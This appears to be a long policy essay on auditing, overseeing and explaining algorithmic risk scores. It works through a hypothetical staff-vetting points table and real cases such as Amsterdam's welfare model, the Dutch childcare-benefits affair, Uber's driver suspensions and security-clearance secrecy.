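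The agency had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. That would give it some of the access that the published summaries don't provide.

### The ICO's recruitment audits

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined more than outputs when it audited companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), its staff read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed the companies' privacy and technical staff. The ICO made 296 recommendations, of which the companies fully accepted 97% and partly accepted the rest.

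Several of the problems would have been hard or impossible to find from selection rates. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Some had collected data from millions of people's profiles on social media and job sites, usually without their knowledge. Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment* highlights a provider that may have tested its tool on its training data, hiding problems with accuracy and bias. A published accuracy figure would not have revealed this, because the figure would have been wrong.

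Some providers guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity, sometimes from a name alone, and the ICO considered these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. New York's rules also forbid auditors to use guessed characteristics. Suppose an auditor at J's agency guesses from names who was born abroad, and mislabels 1,000 people in that group and 1,000 of the others. If the errors are unrelated to the flags, the ratio falls from 1.71 to about 1.47, which understates the disparity. The agency would have to ask staff where they were born, and should keep the answers away from the reviewers.

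The ICO's audits were voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide may not have taken part. The audits also excluded generative AI. ICO (2024) says it later confirmed that the companies had carried out its recommendations, although one company quoted in the same announcement described the work as still under way.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Journalists got deeper access to Smart Check, a model Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and learned from 3,400 past investigations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable additive model.

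The city gave the reporters several versions of the model and extensive documentation, but EU data protection law prevented it from sharing real applicants' scores. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the workaround, in which the reporters wrote the tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the reporters received only the combined results. This is close to the remote access that Casper and colleagues propose, and it shows that privacy law needn't prevent a thorough audit.

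Its weakness is that the reporters had to trust the officials to run the tests honestly. An auditor on less friendly terms with the officials could include some questions with known answers. For example, if J's agency has already reported 300 flags for the year, the auditor's code should also count 300.

Tests before the pilot had found that the first version wrongly flagged applicants of non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those of Western nationality, and was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city changed how much weight each training case carried, and the model then wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. But when the city tried the model on live applications, it still showed some biases, including one against women, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). The model was also no more effective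 than the caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

So a readable model, outside advice and a successful bias test before launch were not enough. The pilot was more informative because it used new applicants. J's agency should repeat its calculation every year and whenever it changes the table.

### Auditing people

Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers for bias. They wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, the opposite of the first model's pattern. Without that comparison, the city would have known that its model was biased but not whether the existing process was any better.

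RAND argues that a model is preferable to human-only decisions because an organisation can audit it. Cabreros and colleagues recommend auditing both a model's performance and its training data, and provide software that lets an organisation measure unfairness, adjust the model and see how much accuracy it loses as a result. An organisation can't adjust a promotion board that precisely. Cen and Alur add that testing human recruiters would require gathering everyone involved to judge the same applications again, and that the recruiters could easily hide their real preferences.

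An organisation can also find bias in human decisions if it has kept good records, as the case of Amsterdam's caseworkers shows. A model's main advantage is that an auditor can more easily test what causes the bias. The auditor can change the travel entry on all 20,000 files and rerun J's table in minutes. Testing human reviewers the same way would take thousands of practice files, and the reviewers might be more careful than usual because they knew they were being tested.

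This advantage also applies only to the model's part of the decision. If J's reviewer opens or closes cases without recording a reason, the auditor can reproduce J's score of 7 exactly and still not know why the agency removed J's access.

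## What regulators and other oversight bodies need to know

An auditor can verify every figure about J's table without settling whether the agency should use it. That decision belongs to an oversight body, which often starts with much less information than an auditor and may not even know that the agency scores its staff.

J's notice would help an oversight body very little, because even a perfect account of one output doesn't show whether the agency runs other scoring systems, which law allows this one, or which official is responsible for it. It also doesn't show how many people the system covers, how often it is wrong or overruled, or what employees complain about. All 300 notices together would show how many people the table flagged and why, but not whom it missed or what the reviewers did next.

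### Registers and inventories

British public bodies describe their algorithmic tools on a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and the government publishes the records. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. A full record names the responsible official and explains how the tool fits into a decision, who reviews its outputs and how people can appeal. An inspector could use this to decide where to start asking questions. But a department can describe its review procedure accurately without reporting how many outputs its reviewers overruled.

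The government launched the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. By January 2025 departments had published only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. Nobody can tell how many records are missing, because there is no separate list of the tools in use. Researchers who searched for New York's hiring audits had the same difficulty.

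American federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office checked the inventories of 20 agencies, which covered about 1,200 uses, and found that only five inventories were complete. The initial government-wide count for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses, including 227 that agencies had classed as affecting people's rights or safety.

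The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, replaced the rules for agencies' use of AI in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, a use is "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement and report the waiver to OMB.

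Much depends on how each agency applies the words "principal basis" to its own systems. J's agency could say that the reviewer's judgment is the principal basis and the score is only a prompt. An overseer could test that claim by checking whether reviewers decide differently when the score is hidden.

The EU's AI Act sets up a database in which providers must register most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act. Public authorities that use these systems must also register that use and include summaries of their impact assessments, but private employers don't have to. Entries for systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Authorities using systems in those fields can also leave out the summaries, so even overseers with access get less information. There can be no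 meaningful figures on how complete the database is until December 2027, when the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply.

J's agency would probably not appear in any of these registers. The British standard allows exemptions for national security, OMB's memorandum excludes intelligence agencies and national security systems, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security. A legislature that wants to know about J's table has to require the agency to report on it.

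### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications officials should check by hand, and until 2018 one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials weren't told why an application had a high score.

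Explaining the risk scores would have helped those officials, but even an exact explanation would not have revealed two other practices that caused much of the harm. In 2014 the authority stopped paying families who used a particular childminding agency because it suspected the agency of fraud. It also read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had failed to pay a few hundred euros of their share of the childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's benefit.

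Overseers could have asked about them years before the affair became a national scandal:

| Year | What happened | What an overseer could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The authority began scoring applications | Which inputs does the model use, and what is the legal basis for each? |
| 2014 | It stopped paying families linked to one childminding agency | How many of them lost their benefits before anyone found a fault in their own file? |
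| 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families, and one of its own lawyers advised compensating them | How many other families have you treated like this, and what have your lawyers advised? |
| 2018 | It removed nationality from the model | How did the rates of checks and confirmed errors differ by nationality while the model used it? |

The 2017 question was probably the most important. A group of 232 families could be mistaken for the result of one failed operation. National figures for stopped payments, overdue objections and demands for full repayment might have shown that the problem went beyond one operation, and nobody needed to understand the model to use them. Parliament did not see the lawyer's advice until 2020.

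Judges reviewed individual cases throughout. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, even though it had the parents' files and could overturn the decisions. A court that hears one appeal at a time may not see how many families a rule is ruining.

A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. In December 2021 the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully processing data about nationality.

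### From 171 complaints to a fine on Uber

The same regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for letting software suspend drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision, which concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022. The regulator found that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects and had not told drivers enough about those decisions. Uber has appealed.

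The Uber drivers first had to discover that they shared a problem. Clavey (2026), in *Uber : 825 millions d’euros d’amende pour la suspension automatique de chauffeurs*, reports that a French drivers' union worked with PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association, to establish that Uber had disconnected some of the union's members, temporarily or permanently. The complaint described the messages drivers received as automatic and strictly identical. Many identical messages suggest that nobody wrote a reason for each case, which a driver could not tell from a single message that gave almost no information.

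The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, then complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. CNIL received the complaint in 2020 and further material in 2021, according to its *Automated decisions* (2026). Because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, EU rules made the Dutch authority responsible for the investigation. It began work in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

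The complaint led to two other fines first. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) fined Uber €10 million for offering drivers guidance on their data only in English and for answering their data requests in a form that wasn't easily accessible. Drivers therefore had trouble using the right that might have revealed how Uber suspended them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024) fined Uber €290 million for transferring drivers' data to the United States.

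For the third fine, the authority had to establish what happened between the software's alert and the loss of the account. It distinguished three situations, and Uber disputes one of them outright:

| Trigger | Consequence | Authority's finding | Uber's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Temporary suspension | No human assessment | It ended this practice in 2021 |
| Low customer ratings | Temporary suspension | No human assessment | It ended ratings-based deactivation in 2022 |
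| Persistently low ratings | Permanent deactivation | Some cases had no human review | A person was always involved |

The dates come from Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), and IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports the dispute over permanent deactivations. To settle that dispute, an investigator needs to know who opened each case, when, what they could see, and whether the account was already closed by then. An explanation of the software's output can't settle it, because "Your average rating fell below the minimum" could be accurate whether an employee spent an hour on the case or never saw it.

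Regulators also need to know whether the reviewer could have decided differently. The French authority describes a "complete absence of human intervention", while Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's account, says that human review must be able to change the outcome and that Uber's could not. Records of who opened the files could prove the first finding, but the second would also require evidence of the reviewers' authority, such as how often they had kept a driver the software had flagged for removal. In its draft guidance of March 2025, the Dutch authority asks for reviewers who have real authority to overrule the software and who use that authority when they should.

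When the fine became public, outsiders could not check how the authority had reached its finding. AFP's *Pays-Bas* reported on 21 August that the authority had not yet published the decision, and the later European summary gives the conclusions without the evidence. The appeal may make more of the evidence public.

It is also unclear how many people the practice affected. Uber called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the authority has published no total. Without one, the public can't judge whether the fine is proportionate to the harm.

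PPC Land also points out that the finding didn't depend on whether Uber's software counted as AI. A register limited to AI might leave out a rule that suspends anyone below a certain rating, because the rule only compares two numbers. It might leave out J's table for the same reason.

### Disclosure to people who can't act on it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) argue in *Seeing without knowing* that transparency can be disconnected from power. If the people who receive information can't make anyone respond to it, disclosure may only make them more cynical. Ananny and Crawford also warn that what disclosure can achieve depends on when it happens.

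The childcare affair supports them up to a point. The Ombudsman published findings in 2017 but could only make recommendations, and the families in that report waited more than two years for compensation. Yet the Council of State had the power it needed, and for years it lacked either a view of the whole practice or the will to question it. Members of parliament and journalists could not overturn repayment demands, but they kept asking for documents until the government had to respond, so information helped even without power, though slowly.

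In the Uber case, the drivers' organisations had no power over the company, so they took what they knew to a regulator that did. The regulator could demand evidence and impose a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, or about €1.78 billion. But its decision came about six years after the complaint and four years after Uber says it had stopped the practices at issue. Uber may have changed its practices because of the investigation, but nothing published shows this. The fine doesn't repay drivers for lost income.

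A regulator that waits for complaints also depends on people knowing they can complain. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. Uber's drivers had a union, a human rights organisation and technical help, but J may not be allowed to tell anyone outside the agency about the flag.

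The objection is therefore strongest against registers that nobody has to read, and weaker against a report that goes to a body with a specific power and a date for using it. For example, the legislature could make the agency's permission to score staff expire every year unless a committee renews it. The committee could then refuse renewal if the report was missing or evasive.

### An annual report for J's agency

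The report has to present some figures together because they would mislead on their own. Suppose reviewers opened cases on 51 of the table's 300 flags and closed the other 249, overruling 83% of flags. Only 26 of the flagged people were real cases, as far as anyone knows, so perfect reviewers would have overruled 274 flags, or 91%. These reviewers opened cases on 27 innocent people and closed the files of two people who were real cases. A committee that saw only the 83% might wrongly take it as proof that the reviewers are too lenient.

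The points table in the following report uses invented figures. The last column shows who has to act on each answer, because a committee can do little with a list of problems if nobody is responsible for fixing them.

**Employee risk scoring: annual report to the parliamentary committee**

| Question | This year | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | A points table with five entries selects files for human review. The agency has no other system that scores staff. | The committee renews or ends permission by 30 June |
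| What is the legal basis? | The personnel security statute; legal opinion attached, including any doubts | The committee's own lawyer reviews it before the vote |
| Whom does it affect? | 20,000 cleared staff, of whom it flagged 300 (1.5%) | The agency must report any extension to new staff before it starts |
| What did reviewers do? | They opened 51 cases and closed 249 flags. They opened cases on 17% of flagged files with the score showing and 14% of similar practice files with it hidden. | The inspector investigates if the gap exceeds 10 percentage points |
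| How often was it wrong? | Investigators confirmed 24 concerns and cleared 27 people. Five missed cases came to light later: reviewers had closed two, and the table had never flagged three. There may be more. | The agency explains each known miss to the inspector |
| What happened to people? | 18 lost their access. Another 9 lost it during an investigation that cleared them, for 31 days on average. | The director reviews any suspension longer than 30 days |
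| Does it treat groups differently? | It flagged 2.25% of staff born abroad and 1.31% of others. Undisclosed travel accounts for the gap. | The inspector checks by 31 March how the agency learns about trips |
| Did people challenge it? | 118 disputed an entry, and the agency corrected 64 records. 12 appealed and 3 won. Two appeals are overdue. | The appeals officer decides both within 10 working days |
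| Is there evidence for each entry? | An outside panel accepted four entries but found no good evidence for counting notice of resignation | The agency supplies evidence within 90 days or drops the entry |
| What changed? | The table and threshold stayed the same. The agency added a question about permission to the reviewer's screen. | The auditor tests whether reviewers now catch more innocent explanations |
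| Who answers for it? | The director of personnel security | The director gives evidence to the committee in May |

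## Withholding parts of an explanation for reasons of security, gaming or privacy

J's agency might give a parliamentary committee its whole points table and still object to showing it to J. Staff who know the table could learn to stay under the threshold, and an explanation might expose another person's records or identify a secret source. Each risk depends on who learns what, so an agency that cites one should have to state what it wants to withhold and from whom.

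### Gaming the table

Children from homes with many books do better at school, so a school could use the number of books to choose its pupils. If parents found out, they could fill the attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule f, and a Contestant, who may then change their file from x to Δ(x) at a cost. The Jury tries to maximise

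Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

which is the chance that the rule's answer about the altered file matches the truth, h, about the original one. The Contestant tries to maximise the average of

f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

where f is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c is the cost of the change. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so people alter their files only if they can get accepted for less than 2.

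A Jury that knows these costs can raise its threshold to allow for them. Suppose the school wants families with at least 200 books, a book costs €10, and a place is worth €1,005 to every family. Any family will buy up to 100 books to get in. If the school publishes a minimum of 200, it will admit families who started with as few as 100. If it publishes 300, it will admit only those who started with 200 or more. But families who started with between 200 and 299 books must each waste up to €1,000 on extra books, and a rich family that valued the place more could still buy its way in.

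Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust way to prevent gaming, because information about a rule can leak and outsiders can often work the rule out from its results. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people also keep trying to game a rule they can't see.

How much harm disclosure does depends on whether people can change an input without changing what it is meant to measure. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) gives the example of students who take easier classes to raise their grades, which makes them no better qualified. The entries in J's table differ a lot in this respect:

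| Entry | Change that reduces the real risk | Change that only hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved debt | Repaying it from income | Moving it to a private lender who keeps no public record |
| Undisclosed foreign travel | Reporting trips | Travelling on a second passport |
| Access to records outside duties | Leaving those records alone | Asking for wider duties first |
| Recent security infraction | Following the rules | Concealing mistakes |
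| Notice of resignation | None | Copying the files first and resigning afterwards |

The agency should want staff to know about the first four. An employee who learns that undisclosed travel counts will probably start disclosing it, which gives the agency information it lacked. Staff could also make the hidden changes, but most of those take effort or carry risks.

Resignation is the only entry with a strong case for secrecy, because a leaker can evade it without giving anything up. But the secret would last only until the agency explained a flag to someone who had resigned. An entry that works only while it is secret is also a poor basis for a decision that the agency must explain.

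### What explanations leak

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy a model, find out whether someone's record was in its training data, or reconstruct a person's private data.

Very few explanations can be enough to copy a model. If the model is linear, one explanation that gives the slope for every input reveals all its weights. In an experiment with handwritten digits, making a copy with 95% accuracy took 10 such explanations, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the model's answers. Counterfactuals also make copying easier, because each one shows where the model's answer changes. The attack in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) produced a copy that agreed with a model of census data about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes an attack that can reproduce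 decision trees exactly.

These attackers could send the model unlimited files, whereas J gets one notice about one file. A vendor that sells access to its model has more reason to worry, but it can restrict queries, and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment allows it to show its secrets to a court or regulator. J's colleagues could copy the points table by comparing their notices, but the agency doesn't sell the table, so the only harm would be the gaming already discussed.

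Leaks about the training data could hurt people who have nothing to do with the decision. If the agency had trained a model on its past investigations, learning that someone's record was in the data would reveal that the agency had investigated them. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tests one way to find out whether a record was in the training data. Training tends to push the boundary between a model's answers away from the records it learns from. Small changes to those records therefore have little effect on the output, so the slopes in an explanation, which measure that effect, are small. An attacker can guess that a record with unusually small slopes was in the training data.

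The attack worked on shopping and hospital-discharge records, which had hundreds or thousands of inputs. It did no better than guessing on census data and records of diabetic patients, which had far fewer. The models for the first two datasets had also memorised much more of their training data. The hospital-discharge model, for example, was 98% accurate on training records but 52% accurate on new ones. An agency can therefore reduce the risk by choosing a model that has few inputs and performs about equally well on training records and new ones.

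Oksuz and colleagues also report an attack on credit data that used the distance from each person to their counterfactual. It identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly naming 1% of everyone else. Suppose an attacker did as well against J's agency, where 300 of the 20,000 staff were in the training data. The attacker would name about 15 of them and 197 other people, so about 93% of the names would be wrong. The attack would reveal little about any one person, though being on the list could still harm the innocent people it named.

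Explanations that show people the past cases behind a decision are much riskier. Shokri and colleagues used them to reconstruct almost an entire training set for some kinds of data, and found that minorities' records were at particularly high risk. J's agency should never explain a flag by showing J the file of a similar employee.

The most direct danger to J is that someone else sees J's explanation. On the points table, the SHAP share for J's debt was 3 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.4, and anybody who knows the weight (3) and the average (0.2) can reverse the calculation:

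2.4 / 3 + 0.2 = 1

So J has a debt. A chart of SHAP values would still disclose J's entries even if they were removed from it. Oksuz and colleagues describe similar attacks on commercial services. Those attacks recovered a person's inputs from explanations even though the person's record had never been in the training data.

Readable models aren't necessarily better for privacy. One study in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that training records were easier to identify from decision trees than from black boxes. Five whole-number weights can hold little information about any one person, but a large tree grown from a few hundred investigations might hold more, so the agency should test whether records can be identified from such a tree before publishing it.

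Developers can add noise to a model's training or to its explanations. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the methods in *DeepLeak* (2026) reduced leaks about training data by 46.5% to 95% and reduced the explanations' usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. But noise in training doesn't protect J's notice, and noise in the notice could give J a wrong reason for the flag. It would be better to send J an exact explanation and control who else can read it.

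Privacy is a good reason to withhold J's notice from other people, but rarely from J. The exception is information about someone else, such as the illness of the colleague J was covering for.

### Sources, methods and thresholds

A security agency may know something only because an informant or a foreign partner reported it. If three people knew about a meeting, telling J that the agency knows about it could let J identify the one who talked. An explanation can also reveal the agency's methods. A leaker who learns that the agency records when files are opened, but not when screens are photographed, will photograph the screen.

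Thresholds are a weaker case. Someone who knows J's table could open forbidden records (4 points) and resign (1 point) without reaching the threshold of 6. The agency could make this harder by hiding the points and the threshold, while still telling J which two entries caused the flag and that correcting either would remove it. J could then dispute both facts but not the weights, so an auditor or the committee would have to judge whether the weights are fair.

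### American clearance decisions

American employees who lose a security clearance get an explanation but can rarely get a court to examine it. Under Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, an agency must explain in writing why someone does not meet the standards, in as much detail as national security and other laws permit. The person can ask for the documents behind the decision, reply, appear in person, and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. Executive Order 10865 entitles contractors' employees to a similar statement of reasons.

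The order's limits are just as important. If the head of an agency certifies that one of these steps would reveal classified information, the employee loses that step and cannot challenge the certification. The order also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. It applies only after an agency has decided against someone, which would be too late for J to prevent a wrong flag from becoming a case.

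Courts don't review the merits of security clearance decisions, largely because of the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base when the Navy refused him a clearance, citing past drinking problems and criminal convictions, two of which he had not disclosed. He knew the reasons and responded to them, but the Court held that the board reviewing his dismissal could not decide whether the Navy was right to refuse the clearance. The Court described clearance as a prediction that requires expertise, and thought an outside body couldn't determine "what constitutes an acceptable margin of error".

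That argument is less convincing for a points table, because an auditor can measure how often the table is wrong, even if the agency must decide how much error to accept. But the rule probably still covers scores. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* describes a CIA psychological evaluation of a man, which the agency said was not a clearance decision. An appeals court still refused to review it, because the evaluation assessed whether he could protect secrets.

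The rule can also keep courts from reviewing an abuse. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026) reproduces a ruling on an FBI analyst with 26 years' service, who said the bureau had suspended her clearance over her political views about the 2020 election. The judge called the allegations troubling but found he had no jurisdiction. In his part of the country, the rule covers suspensions and investigations as well as final decisions, so an employee there could not challenge a flag in court.

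Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that a district judge restored the lawyer Mark Zaid's security clearance in December 2025, and that an appeals court heard the government's challenge in May 2026. Foretek's *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (2026) reports that on the same day as that hearing, a government lawyer argued that courts could not review a revocation even if the president had ordered it because someone refused to pay a bribe.

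In the published American vetting process, a human still makes the final decision. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) explains that adjudicators apply 13 public guidelines, which cover finances, foreign influence and the handling of protected information, among other things. A debt doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, and adjudicators consider its cause and what the person has done about it. So the government already tells potential leakers most of what J's table would reveal, except the weights and the threshold.

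People with clearances are also subject to continuous vetting, in which the government keeps checking records. Software runs many of these checks and alerts staff. The Defense Department has also used computers to approve some lower-level clearances when the investigation found nothing of concern, while people decide the doubtful cases. This arrangement needs less explanation than J's table because the computer can only approve clearances, not deny them.

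No public evidence shows an American agency revoking security clearances on the basis of a machine-learned score, but this is weak evidence that none does, because the public rules on federal AI exclude national security systems. *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues, 2022) warned that algorithms used in the process could introduce racial bias. It also found that the process collects no data on race, so an auditor would first have to link clearance records to hiring records. *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience* (2026), also from RAND, describes official information about even the unclassified parts of the process as often incomplete, inconsistent and hard to find, which the need to protect secret sources does not explain.

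### The No Fly List

For years, Americans barred from flying couldn't find out whether they were on the government's No Fly List. They could file a complaint, but the reply neither confirmed nor denied that they were listed. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court in Oregon ruled that this denied them due process. The judge suggested that the government could give people an unclassified summary of its reasons or show the classified reasons to a lawyer with a security clearance.

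Since the government changed the procedure in 2015, people who challenge a ban can learn that they are on the list. According to Papers, Please! (2019), a campaign site, they then get a summary of some of the reasons and of whatever evidence the government thinks it can safely disclose. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), an appeals court accepted the new procedure for the four remaining plaintiffs. It also held that requiring a prediction of future crimes did not by itself make the criteria for the list too vague.

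A partial summary is better than no explanation, since someone who learns that the reason is a particular trip can explain it. But the person can't tell whether the undisclosed reasons would have been enough for a ban on their own. The ACLU (2019), whose lawyers represented the four men, said that each had been unable to fly for more than nine years and that none had ever faced a criminal charge.

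### The essence of the case

European courts have tried to set a minimum level of disclosure that secrecy can't override. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. Each had a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who could see and challenge the secret evidence but generally couldn't discuss the case with the detainee after seeing it.

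The court accepted this only where the detainee knew enough to give the advocate useful instructions. Some of the men knew that the government accused them of meeting named suspects at particular times and places, and they could answer that accusation. Others knew they were accused of raising money for terrorism but had not seen the evidence linking the money to terrorism. Because they didn't know which link to deny, their advocates couldn't ask where the money really went, and the court found that they had not had a fair chance to challenge their detention.

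The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar minimum in *ZZ* (C-300/11, 2013), which concerned a French-Algerian man whom Britain had refused to let in. It held that he must always learn the essence of the grounds against him, but that the evidence could stay secret if a national court found that security required it. If the national court finds that security doesn't justify the secrecy and the government still refuses to disclose the material, the court must decide the case without it.

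Neither ruling guarantees J as much. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and sued for discrimination had no absolute right to the gist of the secret case against him, partly because his liberty was not at stake. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Regner v. Czech Republic* (2017). A defence official had lost his clearance without learning any of the reasons, and the court found by ten votes to seven that he had been treated fairly, because the Czech courts had seen all the secret documents and could overturn the decision.

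The judges in those cases could at least read the reasons, but when a decision comes from an opaque model, there may be none to read. In C-817/19 (2022), the Court of Justice reviewed EU rules under which police compare air passengers' data with criteria set in advance. It ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria or their weights without human review, partly because it might be impossible to work out why such a system had selected a passenger, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy. The Court was also concerned about errors, since human checks had cleared at least five in six of the people identified by automated processing in 2018 and 2019.

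The Court did not require the police to publish their criteria, but a passenger must be able to understand how the system works well enough to decide whether to go to court. The judge must then be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security prevents it. An agency can withhold a points table from J and still show it to a judge, but full access may not help the judge if the agency uses a model that nobody can follow.

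### Who sees what in J's case

Tiered disclosure gives each person as detailed an explanation as they need and can safely have. In J's actual case, there is almost nothing to withhold, because both entries came from ordinary records and the full notice reveals no source.

A harder version of the case replaces the records access with undisclosed travel. J's total is then 3 + 3 = 6, still just enough for a flag. Suppose a foreign intelligence service reported the trip in confidence. The agency has several ways to tell J:

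| What the agency tells J | Can J answer it? |
|---|---|
| "We have security concerns about you." | No |
| "You have not disclosed foreign travel." | Only by denying it, because J doesn't know which trip to explain |
| "You were abroad between 3 and 17 April and did not report it." | Yes, for example with hospital records or a copy of a report sent to the wrong office |
| "A partner service saw you in a hotel in Vienna on 9 April." | Yes, but this could expose the source |

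The third version contains the essence of the accusation. The fourth would help J a little more, perhaps by suggesting that the partner confused J with another guest, but it would put the source at risk. The agency could therefore divide the information like this:

| Recipient | What they see | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| J | The debt in full, the dates of the alleged trip, the fact that correcting either entry would lift the flag, and the name of the official who approved withholding the rest | Dispute either entry and appeal against the secrecy |
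| J's reviewer | The points, the threshold, and the partner's report with an assessment of its reliability | Ask the partner for more, or close the file |
| Cleared advocate for J | Everything the reviewer sees | Argue that the report is unreliable or that J could safely know more |
| Cleared auditor | The table, all staff files and every decision to withhold something | Measure how often withheld entries turn out to be wrong |
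| Legislative committee | In public, the number of withheld entries and what happened in those cases; in closed session, the table and threshold | Change the rules or end the agency's permission to score staff |

The official who approves withholding information should not be the one investigating J, and the approval should expire unless someone renews it. The partner's report may need protection for decades, while an investigation that J might disrupt could be over in a month. The auditor, who already needs most of this access, should also review a sample of withheld items to check whether the stated reasons were true.

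### Rebutting what is hidden

J can't correct an entry without knowing what it is, and others may not be able to correct it for J. If the agency had called the access log secret, a cleared advocate could have studied it without learning that J was covering for a sick colleague.

According to the agency's annual report, employees' objections led it to correct 64 records. If the 300 people it flagged had about 640 entries between them, about one in ten was wrong. At that rate, among 40 entries that the agency withheld completely, around four would be wrong and nobody could object to them. The true number could well be higher, because an informant's secret report is harder to check than a credit register.

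Defenders of secrecy reply that a clearance is not a right and that losing one is not a punishment. On this view, an agency may accept some unfair refusals to prevent one disastrous leak. That is a reasonable argument for refusing clearance in doubtful cases, but the agency can't know how doubtful J's case is until it has heard J's answer. A hidden mistake also wastes time that reviewers could have spent on a real case.

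Advocates and auditors can partly compensate for withholding information from the person. An advocate can notice that the partner's report rests on one unnamed witness, and an auditor can discover that a source is often wrong. Neither can supply J's side of the story, so they work best when J is also told the essence of the case. In cases like *Regner*, where the person is told nothing, a judge with full access can find contradictions in the file but can't find what it leaves out.

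It is better to limit what an agency may do with an accusation it can't disclose. In 2009 the House of Lords required the British government to tell terrorism suspects enough to answer the case for their control orders, which restricted where they could go and whom they could meet. The government revoked some of the orders rather than disclose more. J's agency could face the same choice between disclosing an accusation and not acting on it whenever it can't safely give J even the dates of a trip. It could use the partner's report as a reason to investigate further, but leave the 3 points out of any decision about J's access. J's total would fall to 3, and the agency would need other evidence to act. A border record of the same trip would be enough, and the agency could show it to J.
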